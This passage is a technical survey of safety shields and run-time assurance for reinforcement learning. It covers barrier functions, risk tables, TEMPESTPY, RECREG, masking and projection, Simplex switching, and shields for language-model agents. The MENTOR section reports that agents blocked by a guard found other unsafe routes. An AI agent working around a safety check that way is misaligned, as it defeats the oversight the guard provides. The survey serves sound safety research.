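The second condition is circular, since it defines accepted actions in terms of accepted actions. One solution is to start with all safe states and repeatedly remove those from which no action is certain to keep the system within the remaining states. No barrier function exists for the variant of the robot that can back away by only 5 centimetres per step. When this robot is less than 5 centimetres from the wall, the worst drift could push it into the wall whatever it did, so the first round removes those distances. Between 5 and 10 centimetres, it could end up at a distance already removed, so the second round removes those too. This continues until no distance is left, so no shield could protect this robot forever. For the original robot, the procedure removes nothing.

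### Solving a game

The removal procedure works best with finitely many states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses it to build a shield automatically from a requirement in temporal logic. One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open. Each time the valve opens or closes, it must stay in that position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

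1. Translate the requirement into an automaton, which here has to remember how recently the valve moved.
2. Describe how the tank can behave with a second automaton.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment chooses what the tank does and the controller chooses the valve's position.
4. Find the *winning region*, the states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does.
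5. Accept an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in the winning region.

The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres after the valve closes before it may open again.

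Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield is correct and that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation no matter what the controller did. But the game counts every run that contradicts the model as a win for the controller. Once the real tank does something the model rules out, the guarantee no longer holds and the shield accepts any action. The system therefore also needs a monitor that detects when the model is wrong.

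Building a shield took two seconds or less in each case for which the paper gives a time. The number of game states is at most the product of the sizes of the two automata. It grows quickly with each variable in the safety property, but it does not depend on the network. In the Atari game Seaquest, the policy received raw screen images, while the shield needed only the submarine's depth, its oxygen supply and the number of divers on board, which it read from the simulator.

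### Proving a rule or looking ahead

A game with finitely many states is an awkward model for continuous quantities. An engineer can instead use a theorem prover to prove a general rule about them. For the robot, the rule could be that commands with u ≤ d − W keep it safe forever, for any drift bound W up to 0.2 metres. The shield then only has to check this inequality at run time, as in the ModelPlex method. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses proofs with parameters such as W, so a shield can accept more actions once measurements justify a smaller W.

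A shield can also compute reachable sets while the system is running. It takes the proposed action, adds a plan for the steps after it, such as full braking, and computes sets containing every state the system could pass through. The shield used by Krasowski and colleagues accepts the action if all these states are safe and either the last set lies in a region known to remain safe or the episode ends there. A calculation of this kind produced the 2.66-metre rule for the warehouse robot. A shield that tries only one plan may reject an action that a different plan, such as swerving, would have made safe.

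A shield can also use probabilities to look ahead. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computes the risk of actions only in states the agent could soon reach, which avoids analysing the whole environment in advance.

| Method | What it needs | Work in advance | Work at each step | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game on automata | A finite model and a requirement in temporal logic | Solve the game | Look up the current state | Number of states |
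| Theorem proving | Equations of motion and an expert | Prove a rule | Evaluate a formula | Human effort for each new kind of system |
| Online reachability | Equations, bounds on disturbances, and a plan that ends somewhere safe | Little, once the safe end region is known | Compute reachable sets | Time available in one control step |
| Risk table | A finite model with probabilities | Compute the risk of every action in every state | Look up the current state | Number of states |

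### Risk tables and TEMPESTPY

If a disturbance has no upper limit, a shield that insists on zero risk may have to reject everything. A risk table lets it accept small risks instead. The risk of an action is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · p(s′), summed over all next states s′,

where p(s′) is the lowest probability of failure that any behaviour could achieve from s′ onwards. If the property has a limit of h steps, p counts only failures within the remaining h − 1.

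Take the robot with random drift, which is −0.1 or 0.1 metres with probability 0.01 each and otherwise 0. If it survives the next step, it can avoid all later risk by backing away, so only the next step counts. At 0.5 metres from the wall, the table would include these entries:

| Command | 0.4 m | 0.5 m | 0.6 m | 0.7 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0% | 1% | 99% | 100% |

A shield with a threshold of 1% accepts the commands of 0.4 and 0.5 metres and rejects the other two.

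In June 2026 Pranger and Könighofer released TEMPESTPY, a Python library for building shields of this kind. The user describes the environment in the modelling language PRISM. TEMPESTPY passes this model and the safety property to a model checker, which computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training. The user chooses a threshold, such as 0.05, and adds the shield to the training program through Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments. Previously, users of the underlying tool, Tempest, had to extract the risk table from its output and write the code connecting it to the training program themselves.

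When every action in a state has a risk above the threshold, TEMPESTPY accepts the actions with the lowest risk. With a threshold of 5%, for example, the shield still allows an action with a 40% risk of failure if no safer one is available.

Pranger and Könighofer tested the library in grid worlds based on MiniGrid, a set of simple environments. Their software writes the PRISM model for these grid worlds automatically. In one of them, the agent had to get past a field of lava on slippery ground, with a 10% chance of slipping towards the lava on some tiles. Shielded agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. An agent without a shield also reached a reasonable reward, but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

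Another grid world had a patrolling adversary. The shield was built on the assumption that the adversary would always make the worst possible move for the agent, and its threshold was 0. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary. Each result is an average over five training runs. The grids are small, and the model checker has to store every state individually, so the method is currently limited to small state spaces.

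### Why a threshold on each action does not bound a whole run

With random drift, the robot's original policy takes a 1% risk of collision at every step once the robot is within a metre of the wall, so a shield with a 1% threshold accepts all of these commands. Over 100 such steps, the risk of a collision grows to about 63%, even though the shield works as designed. The table's 1% figure assumes that the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards, but this policy takes the same risk again at the next step.

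*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem has no perfect solution. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into corridor A or corridor B, each of which has a safe action and an action that certainly causes a crash. The probability of a crash must not exceed 0.5. A policy that crashes in only one corridor meets this limit, but a policy that crashes in both does not. When the robot is in A, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in B. If the shield blocks the crash in either corridor, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit. If it blocks neither, it also allows the policy that always crashes. So no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with any policy that meets it. This conflict disappears when the limit is zero, which is why Alshiekh and colleagues could prove both properties.

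A shield can still enforce the limit if it also blocks some acceptable policies. A shield that assumes the worst about everything it can't observe is safe, but in the experiments it allowed no more than one that permits only the safest actions. Heck and colleagues therefore build a shield from a log of the agent's past choices. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through the log and adds each choice if the worst policy the shield would then permit stays within the limit. The order of the log matters because a useless risk near the start can use up the allowance for a useful one later.

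In a test of managing a device's power supply, an agent that ignored safety reached a bad state with probability 0.479, above the limit of 0.05.

| Shield | Probability of a bad state | Share of choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on each action, relative to the safest action | 0.479 | 100% |
| Only the safest actions | 0 | 77.1% |
| Built from a log | 0.050 | 84.8% |

The threshold shield blocked no actions, while the shield built from a log gave the agent more freedom, up to the full permitted risk. Another version builds the same kind of shield during operation and made about 700 decisions per second even in the slowest test. It can allow new choices only after an episode ends, because updating after every step can push the total risk over the limit.

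### RECREG and the risk budget

RECREG (Goodall and Belardinelli, October 2026) uses a risk budget instead of a log. It trains a task policy to maximise reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of a violation. At step t, the shield accepts the task policy's action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy for the rest of the run is below εₜ. The values of εₜ can sum to at most ε, the limit for the whole run.

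For an episode of T steps, each allowance can be ε/T. A run without an end needs allowances that shrink, such as

εₜ = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²).

With ε = 5%, the risk limits for the first three steps are about 3.04%, 0.76% and 0.34%, so the robot could take a 1% risk at the first step but not at any later step.

Each accepted action raises the run's risk by at most its allowance, so the total stays within ε if the backup policy has no risk at the start. Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem requires only that this starting risk be below ε, which isn't enough. Suppose a five-step episode has a limit of 5%, or 1% per step, and begins with an unavoidable risk of 4%. The shield rejects the task policy's first action, but the backup policy has to take the same risk. The shield can then accept four more risks of just under 1% each, for a total of almost 8%. Subtracting the starting risk from ε before setting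 the allowances would keep the total within ε.

As described earlier, the guarantee is weaker in the modes that know less about the environment. Each mode obtains the risk of an action differently:

- The exact mode computes it by model checking from known transition probabilities.
- The model-based mode estimates these probabilities by counting what happened after each action, and it leaves a margin for estimation error. Its guarantee begins only once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. For 100 states, five actions, a ten-step look-ahead and an error of 0.01, the formula gives on the order of a billion tries of each action in each state. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover that.
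- The model-free mode learns the risk directly from experience. Its convergence proof gives no bound at any particular point in training.

All three proofs also assume that a dangerous action reveals itself within a fixed number of steps.

RECREG met its safety target in almost all of the small test environments, and the exceptions were mostly in the larger ones. The next table compares RECREG's exact mode with ProbShield, an earlier method that is also given the transition probabilities. Each cell gives the measured probability of a safe episode, followed by the average return.

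| Task | Required probability | RECREG | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaStreaming | 0.96 | 0.951, −21.4 | 0.990, −26.0 |
| BridgeCrossing | 0.95 | 1.000, 1.00 | 0.978, 0.93 |
| ColourBombV2 | 0.99 | 0.997, 26.3 | 0.985, 19.0 |
| MiniPacman | 0.99 | 0.997, 0.995 | 0.993, 0.966 |

RECREG had a higher return than ProbShield on every task. Each method fell short of the required probability once, by no more than the reported margin of error. ProbShield divides its remaining risk among all possible next states, so the agent has a more complicated choice to learn.

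For tasks with images, Goodall and Belardinelli combined RECREG with DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that builds a neural model of the environment. The shield simulates the proposed action and the backup policy many times in this model and counts the violations. In Seaquest, one rule was that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG earned more reward than the other methods and rarely broke the rule. However, the safety guarantee applies only if the learned model is accurate enough, which nobody has proved for a network of this kind.

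### Hidden states and several agents

A shield that cannot observe the full state must accept only actions that are safe in every state consistent with its observations. If the robot's distance sensor can be wrong by 5 centimetres, the rule becomes u ≤ reading − 0.15. The robot always has an accepted command, but when it touches the wall and the sensor reads −0.05, the only one is to back away at its full 20 centimetres per step. Earlier readings can narrow down the possible states, so a shield that remembers them can accept more actions. Pranger and Könighofer credit Carr, Jansen and colleagues with extending shields to partially observed settings. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, the guarantee in these settings requires knowing which transitions are possible.

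With several agents, a single shield has to check combinations of actions. Ten robots with five actions each have almost 10 million combinations at every step. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling avoid this by giving each agent its own shield, which assumes that the other agents meet certain guarantees. For example, the shields of two robots in a corridor could each keep their robot on its own side of a line. The proof for each robot then depends on the other's shield working. TEMPESTPY can instead treat agents outside the shield's control as adversaries, which requires no such guarantees but restricts the protected agents more.

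### Shields for language-model agents

Language-model agents act by calling software tools, for example to search for flights or make a payment. A shield can check each call before it runs. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds such shields from written company procedures. In its example, an agent booking a business trip must check the distance first, may not book a flight for trips under 500 kilometres, and may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available.

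Language models first translate the manual into temporal logic and into constraints on the details of each call, such as the class of seat. As with the water tank, the software turns the temporal rules into a game, this time between the agent and the tools' possible responses. The shield then blocks any call that would leave the agent unable to guarantee that it will follow the rules. A solver separately checks the details of each call. The shield also suggests calls that would bring the task closer to completion and stops the agent from finishing while a required step is missing. In tests across eight domains, small open-weight models with the shield followed the procedures better than proprietary models without it.

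The formal guarantee covers only the step from the translated rules to the blocked calls. Anand and colleagues test the translation on example runs, but they state that these tests do not prove it captures every requirement. During operation, another language model converts the user's request and the tools' outputs into the events used in the rules. If it wrongly marks a trip as urgent, the shield may allow a business-class booking that the manual forbids. The game also models only which tool the agent calls, so its proof that the agent can still finish correctly does not cover the limits on the details of each call.

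Translating requirements into a formal language is a serious weakness. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents and found no system with a formal safety guarantee for whole tasks. On one benchmark, language models translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of requirements correctly into a formal planning language. MENTOR uses a different language, so its error rate could differ.

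The run-time guarantees in the review cover only single steps or short horizons, whereas MENTOR's game accounts for the rest of the task. This difference could matter a great deal. In one reviewed study, a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

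## Correcting unsafe actions, and the effect on learning and speed

When a shield rejects an action, the system needs a substitute. Any substitute the shield accepts preserves the safety proof, but the choice affects how well the system performs its task, what a policy learns during training, and how much computation each step takes.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sort the possible corrections into three kinds. *Replacement* leaves accepted actions alone and swaps a rejected one for a substitute ψ(s), which depends only on the state:

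ã = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ã = ψ(s) otherwise,

where a is the action the policy requests and ã is the one the system carries out. The substitute can come from a failsafe controller or from a random draw among the accepted actions. The random draw requires knowing the set of accepted actions, which can take too long to compute.

*Projection* carries out the accepted action closest to the request:

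ã = the action b that minimises dist(a, b), subject to φ(s, b) = 1.

Engineers often use a barrier condition as the constraint, such as u ≤ g·d − 0.1 for the robot, where g is the largest share of its margin that the robot may use in one step. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, finding the closest action is usually a quadratic program, which solvers handle efficiently.

The other common form of projection uses *model predictive control*. At each step, a solver searches for a sequence of actions that keeps the predicted states safe and ends in an invariant set, with the first action as close as possible to the one the policy proposed. If it finds none, the system continues with the previous sequence, which leads to the invariant set. Moving obstacles complicate both forms, because a barrier function is harder to find and the invariant set may change with time.

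*Masking* stops the policy from choosing an unsafe action in the first place. With a finite list of actions, the mask sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the others:

π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a)·π(a|s) / Σ φ(s, b)·π(b|s), summed over all actions b.

Suppose the robot chooses among commands to move 0.4, 0.9 or 1 metre, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. When the robot is 1 metre from the wall, the mask removes the 1-metre command and raises the probability of each of the others to 0.5.

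For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose squeezing the whole range of actions into the accepted range. If the full range runs from l to m and the accepted one from l′ to m′, then

ã = l′ + (a − l)·(m′ − l′)/(m − l).

At 1 metre, the robot's full range is −0.2 to 1 and its accepted range is −0.2 to 0.9. The corrections then give:

| Correction | Request for 1 m | Request for 0.5 m |
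|---|---|---|
| Replacement by a failsafe controller | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | Anything from −0.2 to 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Projection (g = 1) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Masking by rescaling | 0.9 | 0.44 |

Rescaling changes the request for 0.5 metres even though it was safe. This calculation omits Krasowski and colleagues' requirement that the two ranges share a centre. The centre of the robot's full range is 0.4, and the shield rejects that command at any distance below 0.5 metres, so the requirement would leave the robot no usable range near the wall.

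The differences accumulate over a run. Suppose the robot uses its original policy and there is no drift. With projection, it stops 10 centimetres from the wall and stays there. With the failsafe controller, it retreats in steps of 10 centimetres to 1.1 metres, advances to 0.1 metres and repeats the cycle, much like the robot with a watchdog. With rescaling, it settles about 34 centimetres from the wall, because at that distance the mask converts the policy's command to advance into a command of 0. All three robots are safe, but only the one with projection reaches its goal and stays there.

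### The benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three corrections on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane. The quadrotor has six state variables and is subject to random disturbances within known bounds. They used TD3, SAC, DQN, and both continuous-action and discrete-action versions of PPO, and trained each combination with ten random seeds. All three corrections used the same invariant set.

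On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest reward on average and corrected the policy less often than projection did. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward at every intervention improved both methods further, raising their average reward above that of learners without a shield.

Projection performed worse partly because it moves actions to the edge of the accepted range, which can leave few options at the next step. If the robot starts 1 metre from the wall, advances 0.9 metres and the worst drift occurs, it ends up touching the wall and can only retreat. The failsafe command of −0.1 leaves it at least 1 metre away. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection problem without a solution, so the team needed a fallback for those steps.

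These results don't establish a general ranking. In both tasks, the best behaviour is to stay near a resting position well inside the safe set, so moving away from the edge does little harm to performance. That wouldn't hold for a robot that has to stop close to a wall. The team's method of continuous masking was also new, and it did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the quadrotor. For discrete actions, the team found masking effective and easy to implement.

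They advise starting with a failsafe controller and a penalty, a combination that was simple to build and among the best performers. They recommend projection mainly to engineers who already have a barrier function or a predictive controller.

### Recording a corrected action

A learning algorithm improves the policy from records of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. After a correction there are two actions to choose from, the one the policy requested and the one the system carried out. Suppose the robot requests 1 metre, projection reduces this to 0.9, and the robot ends up 0.1 metres from the wall. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this step:

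- *Naive:* record the request for 1 metre with the reward the robot received.
- *Adaption penalty:* record the same request, but subtract a penalty from the reward.
- *Safe action:* record the command of 0.9 metres with the reward the robot received.
- *Both:* add the second and third records to the training data.

The third seems the most accurate, since the robot did move 0.9 metres. But it can mislead an *on-policy* algorithm such as PPO, which assumes that the current policy chose the recorded actions. PPO compares how likely each action is under the new policy and the old one, and makes actions that turned out well more likely. If the policy's requests follow a bell curve centred on 1 metre with a standard deviation of 0.1, a failsafe command of −0.1 is 11 standard deviations from the centre. The policy would practically never choose it, so the comparison means little. *Off-policy* algorithms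 such as TD3, SAC and DQN can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose.

On the pendulum, after training with projection and safe-action records, discrete PPO still needed a correction in 28% of steps, compared with 3% with naive records and none with the penalty. TD3 needed none even with safe-action records. On the quadrotor, averaged over all five algorithms, safe-action records improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement, probably because replacement changes the action more. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend the penalty where possible, and safe-action records only for off-policy algorithms.

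Naive records have their own weakness, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. At half a metre from the wall, projection turns requests for 0.5, 0.7 and 1 metre into the same command of 0.4, so all three lead to the same reward and next state. If the task were to stop 30 centimetres from the wall, the best command would be 0.2, but a policy that requests 0.7 would earn no more reward by requesting slightly less. A penalty of w·(a − ã)² solves this. It is 0.09w for a request of 0.7 and 0.01w for 0.5, so smaller requests score better until they reach the accepted range.

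An engineer can also make the projection part of the policy and calculate how each change in the request affects the corrected action. The aliasing remains, because a small change to a request for 0.7 still produces a command of 0.4. Markgraf and colleagues compared this design on four tasks with one that treats the projection as part of the environment. They proved that both designs produce identical updates for A2C, an algorithm that chooses actions partly at random. For TD3, which trains a deterministic policy, treating the projection as part of the environment usually worked better. With added penalties, making the projection part of the policy worked at least as well, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

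Penalties can also reduce task performance, as they did slightly with A2C on a navigation task whose shortest route passes close to obstacles. The wall robot has the same problem because its best command is at the edge of the accepted range. Random exploration around that command triggers the shield about half the time, so a penalty would teach the robot to stop farther from the wall.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a safety filter need not limit how good a policy can become. Training can leave the safety constraints to the filter and still achieve the same performance in the long run as training that takes them into account. But a filter that rejects too many safe actions does limit performance. With g = 0.5 and no drift, the robot never gets closer than 20 centimetres to the wall, however good its policy is.

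### Whether the policy is safe without its shield

A policy that always requests 1 metre performs perfectly behind the projection shield, because the shield reduces each request to the largest safe command. The robot moves as fast as it safely can and stops just before the wall. Without the shield, the same policy drives into the wall at full speed. Training with naive records cannot distinguish this policy from one that requests the safe command itself, because both earn the same reward.

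Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested how often such dependence develops. *Run-time assurance* covers modules, including shields and watchdogs, that monitor a controller and correct unsafe commands. They trained 880 agents with PPO and SAC, using ten random seeds for each set-up, and tested every agent with the module on and off. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions under speed limits.

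The modules either switched to a backup controller or made the smallest safe change to the action, as projection does. They used either a precomputed safe set or a simulation of the backup controller to determine when to intervene. The table shows some of the PPO docking results. A violation is a step in which the spacecraft broke a speed limit.

| Task and module | Penalty for interventions | Docked, module on | Docked, module off | Violations per run, module off |
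|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, backup, precomputed set | No | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| 2D, backup, precomputed set | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| 2D, backup, simulation | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| 2D, backup, simulation | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| 2D, projection, precomputed set | No | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| 2D, projection, precomputed set | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| 3D, backup, simulation | No | 50% | 44% | 152 |
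| 3D, backup, simulation | Yes | 89% | 92% | 1.2 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the module, and that a penalty makes this less likely. The violations are a further reason not to remove it. The agents in the first row docked almost as often without the module, but they broke a speed limit in about two-thirds of their steps. Even the best agents in the table averaged about one violation per run.

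The penalty in the docking tasks was only 0.001 points for each step with an intervention, compared with a reward of 1 point for docking. The penalised agents in the fourth row needed about 108 interventions per run with the module on, so they lost only 0.11 points. A larger penalty might have worked better, but the team left this for later work.

Chance also had a large effect. The team trained four groups of 2D agents without a module, penalising violations instead, and the share that docked with the module off ranged from 68% to 93%. Small differences between rows of the table may therefore be due to chance. SAC seldom learned to dock, perhaps because the rewards had been tuned for PPO, so the docking results provide little evidence about dependence in off-policy learning.

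On the pendulum, most agents did equally well with and without the module. The exception was PPO with safe-action records, which had an average return of 851 out of 1,000 with the module on and 307 with it off. With the module off, the pendulum left its safe range after an average of 65 of the 200 steps. SAC with the same kind of records scored about 985 either way, which supports Krasowski and colleagues' advice to use these records only with off-policy algorithms.

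Across all the experiments, training without the module and penalising violations was the most effective method. That is an option in a simulator, but not where violations during training would cause damage. For those cases, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using the module with a penalty.

*CBF-RL* (2025) combines a barrier-based filter with a reward for staying away from danger, aiming to remove the filter after training. The resulting policies avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter, both in simulation and on a real robot. This suggests that a policy can learn the filter's behaviour, but an engineer would have to verify the policy itself to keep a guarantee without the filter.

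Adding a filter only after training can also reduce performance, as with the robot that stops 34 centimetres from the wall when its actions are masked. *FAITH* (2026), which uses a learned filter with no formal guarantee, reports that return fell when the policy was no longer trained through the filter, because the policy had not adapted to the corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns tactics that seldom trigger the filter.

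*Learning When to Act* (2026) gives an example of such cooperation. Its policies choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. On CartPole, the average wait was 0.308 seconds with run-time assurance and 0.167 seconds without it. The improvements on a pendulum and a quadrotor were smaller. The comparison removed the run-time assurance module and its penalty together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

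### Running the shield only where it is needed

If the shield has to stay on, it adds computation to every step, and the amount depends on the type of correction. A failsafe controller supplies one substitute however many actions there are, while masking has to check every action on a finite list. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that correcting an action after the policy selects it often takes less computation, because the shield has to find only one safe action.

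Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the computation by switching the shield off wherever they have proved that the policy is safe without it. They tested this on two navigation tasks and trained more than 250 agents for each. In the first, Particle World, an agent must reach a target while avoiding walls and obstacles. It has distance sensors in four directions and moves in one of those directions at each step. The safety property is that it never takes a step longer than the distance to the nearest obstacle in that direction.

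The five best agents in Particle World reached the target in 91% to 97% of trials and had no collisions in 100 random trials. All five failed verification, and the team found no agent that was safe for every input. In further tests without a shield, the five had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62%. At the highest of these rates, an agent still has a 54% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision.

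A full shield prevented every collision, but running the policy with it took 31 to 40 times as long as running the policy alone. The shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, so most of its checks confirmed that the policy's choice was safe. The slowdown was this large partly because the policy network is tiny, with two hidden layers of 16 units, while the shield had to enforce 1,000 logical formulas.

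Verification-guided shielding adds several steps before deployment:

1. The sampling method ε-ProVe divides the inputs into regions that are probably safe and regions that may be unsafe. This took 4 to 8 minutes per agent.
2. The verifier Marabou checks each region that is probably safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region joins the unsafe ones. This took 1.4 to 2.3 hours.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 on average, into fewer and larger ones. These may include some safe inputs, which costs time but does not weaken the guarantee.

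During operation, the system checks whether the current input lies in one of the merged regions and runs the shield only if it does. In Particle World, the shield was active in 29% to 45% of steps, and the running time fell to between 13 and 22 times that of the policy alone. The team also tried compressing the regions into a single logical formula, but checking the formula was slightly slower than checking the regions directly.

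The saving depends on where the system spends its time. The wall robot, for example, soon enters the zone where its original policy needs a shield and stays there, so the shield would be active at almost every step of a long run.

The method lowers only the average computation time, so it doesn't help if the processor is too slow to finish a shield check within one control step. Engineers must also remap the regions after any retraining. The proof for each region must cover everything the shield would enforce, including that a safe action will still be available at the next step.

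In the second task, Mapless Navigation, a robot finds its way using seven laser distance readings. The running time was 4.4 to 4.8 times that of the policy alone with the full shield, and 1.5 to 3.6 times with the guided shield. The shield was active in from 1.3% of steps for one agent to 61.7% for another.

The team skipped the formal verification step in this task to save time, so the regions without a shield are only probably safe, based on ε-ProVe's sampling. Even a full proof would not have excluded every collision, because the laser beams are 30 degrees apart. At a distance of 1 metre, the gap between neighbouring beams is about half a metre, wide enough for the sensor to miss a table leg.

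## Switching to a verified backup controller

In the *Simplex architecture*, a monitor, or watchdog, switches control from the learned policy to a backup controller simple enough to verify. Unlike a shield, which corrects single actions, the backup stays in control for as long as the danger lasts.

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the idea in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), engineers first used it to try out complicated new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running. Like those new controllers, a learned policy may perform better than the old controller, but nobody can prove that it is safe.

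### When control has to pass

A state is *recoverable* if the backup can start from it and keep the system safe forever. The *recovery region* is the set of states for which the engineer has proved this. At each check, the monitor works out which states the system could reach under the policy before the next check. It lets the policy continue only if all those states are safe and the system is certain to be in the recovery region at the next check. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately. It can still keep the system safe because the previous check ensured that the present state is recoverable. As with a shield, the proof covers any policy, provided that the system starts in the recovery region.

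Suppose the backup for the robot at the wall is a steady retreat, u = −0.1. The next distance is then d + 0.1 + w, which is never less than d, so every distance of 0 or more is recoverable. If the monitor checks every step, it applies the same test as the shield and allows the policy to act whenever d − u − 0.1 is at least 0. The original policy passes this test at distances of 1.1 metres or more.

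If the monitor checks only every third step, the policy issues three commands between checks. Each can bring the robot 1.1 metres closer to the wall, so d must be at least 3.3 metres. From 3.2 metres, the worst drift would take the robot to 2.1 metres, then to 1 metre, then 10 centimetres past the wall before the next check. A switch that takes two steps to act after the monitor's decision would need the same margin.

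### Handing control back

Returning control as soon as the policy's next action passes the test can make the two controllers alternate rapidly, which engineers call *chattering*. For example, suppose there is no drift and a slower policy always advances by 0.1 metres. When the robot is at 0.2 metres, the monitor accepts the advance and the robot moves to 0.1 metres. The monitor then rejects the next advance, and the backup returns the robot to 0.2 metres. The motor reverses at every step, which wears it out. Alternating between two controllers can also make a system unstable, even if each controller is stable alone.

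The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which sets a stricter condition for returning control to the policy than for letting the policy keep it. If the policy regains control only when the robot is 1 metre from the wall, the controllers switch every nine steps instead of every step. But the robot then spends more time far from the wall, and it still never settles.

Whether it can settle depends on the backup's purpose. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *recovery* guardrails, which only prevent a violation, from *reversionary* ones, which switch to a simpler controller that can also complete the mission. The steady retreat is a recovery guardrail. The robot's corrected policy, min(d, 1) − 0.1, could serve as a reversionary one, since it is safe from every distance and brings the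 robot to within 20 centimetres of the wall. With that backup, the original policy would cover the long approach and the corrected one would finish it, without the interference that the Applied Physics Laboratory's team feared.

### The cost of a small recovery region

The proved recovery region is usually smaller than the true one. If the engineer could prove the robot's backup safe only from 0.5 metres outwards, the monitor would have to stop the original policy at 1.6 metres instead of 1.1, even though the robot had not changed. Overestimating the region would be dangerous, because it would include states from which the backup fails.

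Simulating the backup during operation can avoid the need to rely on a small precomputed region. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) does this for aircraft. It starts from a small set of states that the backup never leaves, such as level flight within the permitted altitudes. As with a shield that looks ahead, a state passes if the simulated backup stays safe and ends in that set after a fixed time. The states that pass can form a much larger region than the original set. But the simulation follows a single predicted path, so disturbances and errors in the model require an extra margin.

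### Switching compared with shielding

After correcting an action, a shield queries the policy again at the next step, whereas a Simplex monitor may leave the backup controller in charge for many steps. Hobbs and colleagues write that filters, which modify actions as a projection shield does, can enforce several constraints at once, while a switch generally handles one or a few and can intervene earlier than necessary.

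However, switching needs less computation than filtering. A filter often has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, whereas a Simplex monitor only has to test whether a predicted state lies in a stored region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) points out that for some systems it is hard to guarantee that the filter's solver finishes in time, and that the optimisation problem may have no solution.

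A backup can also make a filter safer. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) compares several filters on ten unsafe driving policies, with 60 runs for each filter. Only the filters built around a backup manoeuvre avoided all collisions, both on the road map used in training and on a new one. Filters that checked one step ahead allowed collisions, mostly at lane boundaries. Avoiding collisions also raised traffic flow from 0.87 vehicles per second to about 1.2, because more vehicles reached their exits.

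### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues do not trust the neural network to be secure, to respond on time or to choose safe actions. They run it under Linux in one virtual machine and put the monitor and the backup controller in another on the same chip. Only the second virtual machine controls the motors. If the network's command arrives late, the monitor can switch to the backup, as it would in a dangerous state.

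Their first test used a rotary pendulum, a rod that must balance upright on the end of a motor-driven arm. An evolutionary algorithm trained the network, which has 128 hidden units, in simulated episodes with a reward. The backup is a conventional linear controller with the recovery region

xᵀPx < 1,

where x contains the two angles and their rates of change, and the matrix P makes this ellipsoid as large as the method allows. The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds. It switches to the backup when xᵀPx reaches 1 and returns control when the value falls below 0.1. After a strong push, the network drove the pendulum towards instability, the backup steadied it, and the network resumed control.

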